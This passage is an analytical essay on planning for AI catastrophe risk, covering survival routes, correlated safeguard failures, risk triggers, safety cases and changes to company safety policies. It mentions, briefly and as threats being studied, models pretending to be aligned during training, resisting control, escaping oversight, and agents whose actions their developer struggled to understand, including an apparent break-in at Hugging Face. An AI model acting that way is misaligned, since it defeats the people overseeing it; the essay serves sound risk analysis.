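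Waiting can also be useful, because people may learn whether the danger is real. Suppose there is the same 10 per cent danger and 50 per cent chance of rescue, and research will settle the question within a year.

| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never act | 5 |
| Act now | 4.5 |
| Wait a year, then act only if the danger is real | 2.7 |

Waiting a year is better because it has a 90 per cent chance of saving the whole cost of action. But this assumes that action will work as well a year later. Acting now is better if the delay cuts the share of the risk that action removes from 50 per cent to below 14 per cent. If the lead time runs out during that year, the research comes too late to be useful. Planners who say they are waiting for more evidence should therefore be able to say what evidence they expect, when it will arrive, and what they could still do by then.

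In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people can't undo a decision and expect to learn more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. They studied the development of wild land, which people can postpone but seldom reverse. Publishing an AI model's weights is a similar decision. A company that waits six months can still publish them but can't take them back once it has, so publication should need stronger evidence than delay. The same reasoning counts against early action that is hard to reverse, such as closing an industry or passing a law that nobody will be able to repeal.

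### Four ways to survive

Planners who can't count on one rescue may hope that at least one of several will work. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use this idea to estimate the risk that AI destroys humanity. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive, each with its own difficulties:

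- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. The recent pace of progress, and the money behind it, make this doubtful.
- **Cultural plateau.** People ban research that would make AI extremely powerful. Every country and company would have to forgo large rewards while its rivals might not.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity. But they would still compete with people for resources and might resist control.
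- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable systems that do have such a goal. This depends on human staff and physical equipment, both of which sometimes fail.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 10 per cent chance of working, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 6 per cent, and at 90 per cent each, it is 1 in 10,000. These inputs are illustrations, and the results vary too widely to settle much by themselves, but they show how confident an optimist has to be. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance needs at least a 75 per cent chance that alignment or oversight works to keep the risk at or below 5 per cent.

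Cappelen and colleagues define each chance on the assumption that the earlier routes have failed. A 50 per cent chance for oversight therefore means 50 per cent in a world where AI is extremely powerful and alignment hasn't worked. Multiplying the chances is correct under that definition, but it is a mistake if someone has judged each route on its own.

An invented example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose controlling AI is either easy or hard, with even odds. If it is easy, each of the four routes works 90 per cent of the time, and if it is hard, each works 10 per cent of the time. Every route then has a 50 per cent chance on its own, and a careless planner would put the risk at 6 per cent. The true figure is

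0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33 per cent.

Once one route has failed, people are probably in the hard world, and the chance that the next route works falls from 50 to 18 per cent.

### Safeguards that fail together

The same problem affects developers' technical methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as with a single safeguard.

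To see which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods with seven conditions that might defeat them. The three cheapest methods train a model on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. They judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI becomes far more capable than its supervisors, or does so in a sudden jump.
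- A model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- A model behaves well in training and badly in new situations.

Other combinations look better in theory, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a model that is pretending. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that go with traits such as honesty. Each method covers most of the other's weaknesses, but both could fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory, and it is based on judgement, not experiments. They also know of no leading model trained with debate.

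Their analysis still suggests that money for extra safety can be better spent on an unreliable safeguard of a different kind than on a reliable copy of an existing one. Suppose the present safeguards fail 10 per cent of the time. Adding another that also fails 10 per cent of the time, in exactly the same conditions, leaves the risk at 10 per cent. Adding one that fails 40 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, cuts the risk to 4 per cent.

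### Triggers and response-time budgets

A plan can also use triggers to settle in advance what people will do if the danger grows. A trigger pairs a measurable condition, such as a test result, with the action that must follow. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes such triggers in the policies of leading AI companies, including conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release.

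A trigger has to come early enough for people to finish responding. If a dangerous ability doubles every *D* months and people need *R* months to respond, the trigger should be no higher than

danger level ÷ 2^(*R*/*D*).

If ability doubles every four months and a response takes a year, the trigger would be one-eighth of the dangerous level. If ability doubles every seven months, it would be a little under a third. Nobody knows the dangerous level for AI, so a developer would have to set the trigger by a cautious guess, and a sudden jump in ability could still pass it unnoticed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes some planning ahead. Companies that follow it define levels of risk, including at least one that their current models haven't reached, and estimate when they might develop models that go beyond the highest.

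Planners can treat the response time as a budget. If they have twelve months, they might allow one for noticing the danger, three for agreeing, four for developing a remedy, two for deploying it and two for delays. If one step overruns, they have to save time elsewhere or move the trigger earlier. Planners can also use the budget to see whether a plan depends on a last-minute rescue. If the remedy requires an invention that may be impossible, nobody can say how long it will take, and the four months allotted to it are only a hope.

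Some laws now limit part of this budget. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, list several deadlines for telling the authorities about an incident:

- California allows 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York's law, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours for safety incidents.
- The European code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

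These deadlines speed up reports of problems a company already knows about. They would have helped less in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its own agents were doing.

### Emergency plans and adaptation

According to Zhang and colleagues, China's emergency law divides the response to any disaster into four phases: preparing, watching for early signs, rescue, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the same phases to generative AI and list ten kinds of incident and four levels of severity. China's national emergency plan lists AI security next to earthquakes and infectious diseases.

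Zhang and colleagues think these arrangements need more work on prevention, since most of China's existing AI rules deal with content and ordinary security rather than catastrophe. They want developers to say in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do at each threshold. They compare such measures to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. A plan for a rescue that may not come needs both prevention and emergency response, because a company can follow its own thresholds perfectly and still be harmed by a disaster that started elsewhere.

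Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, concentrate on protecting society from AI that already exists. They argue that controls on developers will cover less and less as training gets cheaper. It cost at least 4.6 million dollars in computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They divide adaptation into three kinds, which a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid can illustrate:

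- Avoidance makes the attack less likely, for example through international agreements to find and prosecute attackers.
- Defence makes it less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to find and repair weaknesses first.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example with backup power for hospitals and rehearsals for restarting the grid.

Governments would repeat a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and measuring whether those responses work. In the decision rule, defence and remedy mostly reduce the loss *L*. They also tend to waste little money if the alarm is false, since a hospital can still use its generator in a storm. A generator doesn't fail for the same reasons as a training method, so it adds the independent protection that Dung and Mai recommend.

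Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation has a limit. New problems may appear faster than society can deal with them, and some of the damage may be permanent. Their remedy for a loss of control to AI decision-makers, for instance, is for government agencies to take power away from the harmful systems, which works only while the agencies are still more powerful.

### Making the developer prove it

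A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. In Britain, offshore oil companies have had to prepare them since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

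Safety cases are useful when a rescue is uncertain because a reviewer can cross out every remedy that doesn't exist yet and see whether the argument still holds. If a developer writes that automated researchers will solve alignment before the next model becomes dangerous, the reviewer should ask what happens if they don't. An honest answer might be that the company will not train that model. The possible rescue would then justify funding the research but not training the model.

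But a safety case depends on the judgment of the people who write and review it. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had not dealt properly with the fire hazard. In 2009, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the document had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for about thirty years. A safety case is supposed to provide evidence of safety instead of relying on such a record.

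### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

A company can abandon its own trigger for pausing, as Anthropic did. Its original commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outran its safety procedures. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contained that promise.

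According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it would fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. It turned some planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry but did not lower any safeguards already in place. It also began publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

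The decision rule partly supports the company's argument. Suppose a pause by every developer would remove half the risk, but a pause by one company would remove only 2 per cent, because the others would carry on. With a loss of 100 and a cost of 2, a joint pause is worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities, but a lone pause never is. Even if the danger were certain and there were no hope of rescue, the benefit of a lone pause would be 0.02 × 100 = 2, which only equals its cost. These numbers are invented, though, and a lone pause may persuade other companies or governments to follow.

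The rule can't excuse making a promise and withdrawing it later. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, because Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in August 2026 and postponed its next model in November. But it made those decisions at the time, so nobody could have relied on them in February.

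Anthropic has kept revising the policy and lists four further versions between April and July 2026. It says the April changes let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request an outside review of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. That gives people other than the executives some control over the evidence, though a review is much weaker than a required pause.

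OpenAI has argued that the law should impose duties on every developer. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that explains how its practices fit existing requirements in California and Europe. In September it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Altman and Brockman want developers to prove safety at each new threshold, which would amount to a compulsory safety case. This would also address Anthropic's complaint about competitors, at least within one country. But the proposal has no legal force until a legislature adopts it, and an agency would then need enough expertise and authority to reject a bad case from a powerful company.

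### The price of acting too soon

The cost of early action may be far higher than 2. If AI could help scientists cure diseases or make clean energy cheap, a long halt would lead to more deaths as well as lost money, and some of the lost inventions might have averted other dangers. With a cost of 20 and the other figures unchanged, early action is never worthwhile if the danger is less than 40 per cent likely to be real. If the danger is certain, early action is worthwhile only if the chance of rescue is below 60 per cent.

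That is a good argument against taking burdensome measures on weak evidence. It is much weaker against measures that impose little burden, such as monitoring agents during tests, and some measures even make it easier to enjoy the benefits. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing knowledge of virology from a model might hinder terrorists but would also hinder students and medical researchers. Better defences against disease would let society keep more of that knowledge in use.

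Rules that come too early can also regulate the wrong thing. A law based on perplexity, the imperfect measure that Altman and Brockman suggest, might restrict harmless models and leave dangerous ones unrestricted. Companies might then work to meet the rule instead of reducing the risk.

Conditional plans avoid part of this cost. If AI systems have a 10 per cent chance of reaching a trigger, a halt that would cost 20 has an expected cost of 2, because it usually won't have to be carried out. Storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976, instead of using it straight away, would have been a conditional plan. Legislators can also require a review of each threshold every year or two, so that a bad one doesn't last. None of this helps if the trigger measures the wrong ability, which is a reason to use several tests.

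### Chalk for a climber who will fall

A stranger objection is that safety work may make the eventual disaster worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper with the subtitle *A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so a decent bystander should refuse. For AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

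1. A safety failure that kills at least 10,000 people is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety work postpones the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't do the safety work. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle because the conclusion seems very implausible, yet they find it hard to avoid.

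The most direct objection is that failure isn't certain. The paper answers that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that causing a disaster requires none of the great precision needed to prevent every one. It adds that even if AI also helps with safety, the dangers will sometimes get ahead. The disagreement is about how far the annual risk can fall. If it never falls below 0.1 per cent, the chance of a failure within a thousand years is at least about 63 per cent. But if it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total chance of failure never exceeds 2 per cent. The argument therefore requires a minimum risk that people can't reduce further, and the paper gives reasons to expect one without showing how high it is.

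People could also limit the damage when a failure comes, or learn enough from small failures to prevent large ones. The philosophers doubt that either would be enough against extremely powerful AI. But they accept that looking only at the first failure can mislead. If a terrorist is going to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and the police can stop only the first attack, they should obviously stop it, even though the first successful attack will then be the bigger one on the town.

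*AI Survival Stories* gives a version of the worry that doesn't assume the rescue is certain to fail. In its example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster as a warning, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues want more work on making sure that an accident leads to a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let the city be destroyed.

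Preventing a disaster and publishing how close it came preserves most of its value as a warning without the deaths. The break-in at Hugging Face did little lasting damage, yet it led to training pauses and calls for new laws. People tend to relax after a near miss unless the report makes clear how easily it could have been worse, so compulsory reports and independent investigations matter. Nobody should count on a real disaster to bring stronger reforms, since even Chernobyl did not lead to compulsory reactor standards.

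Some safety work does resemble the chalk. OpenAI repaired the damage from its July outage and then resumed the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. A repair that only lets people carry on as before can lead to a worse failure later. The argument is no reason to reject a measure that keeps the climber at four feet, such as a trigger that halts training. The three philosophers say their reasoning might even support a ban on some kinds of AI research.
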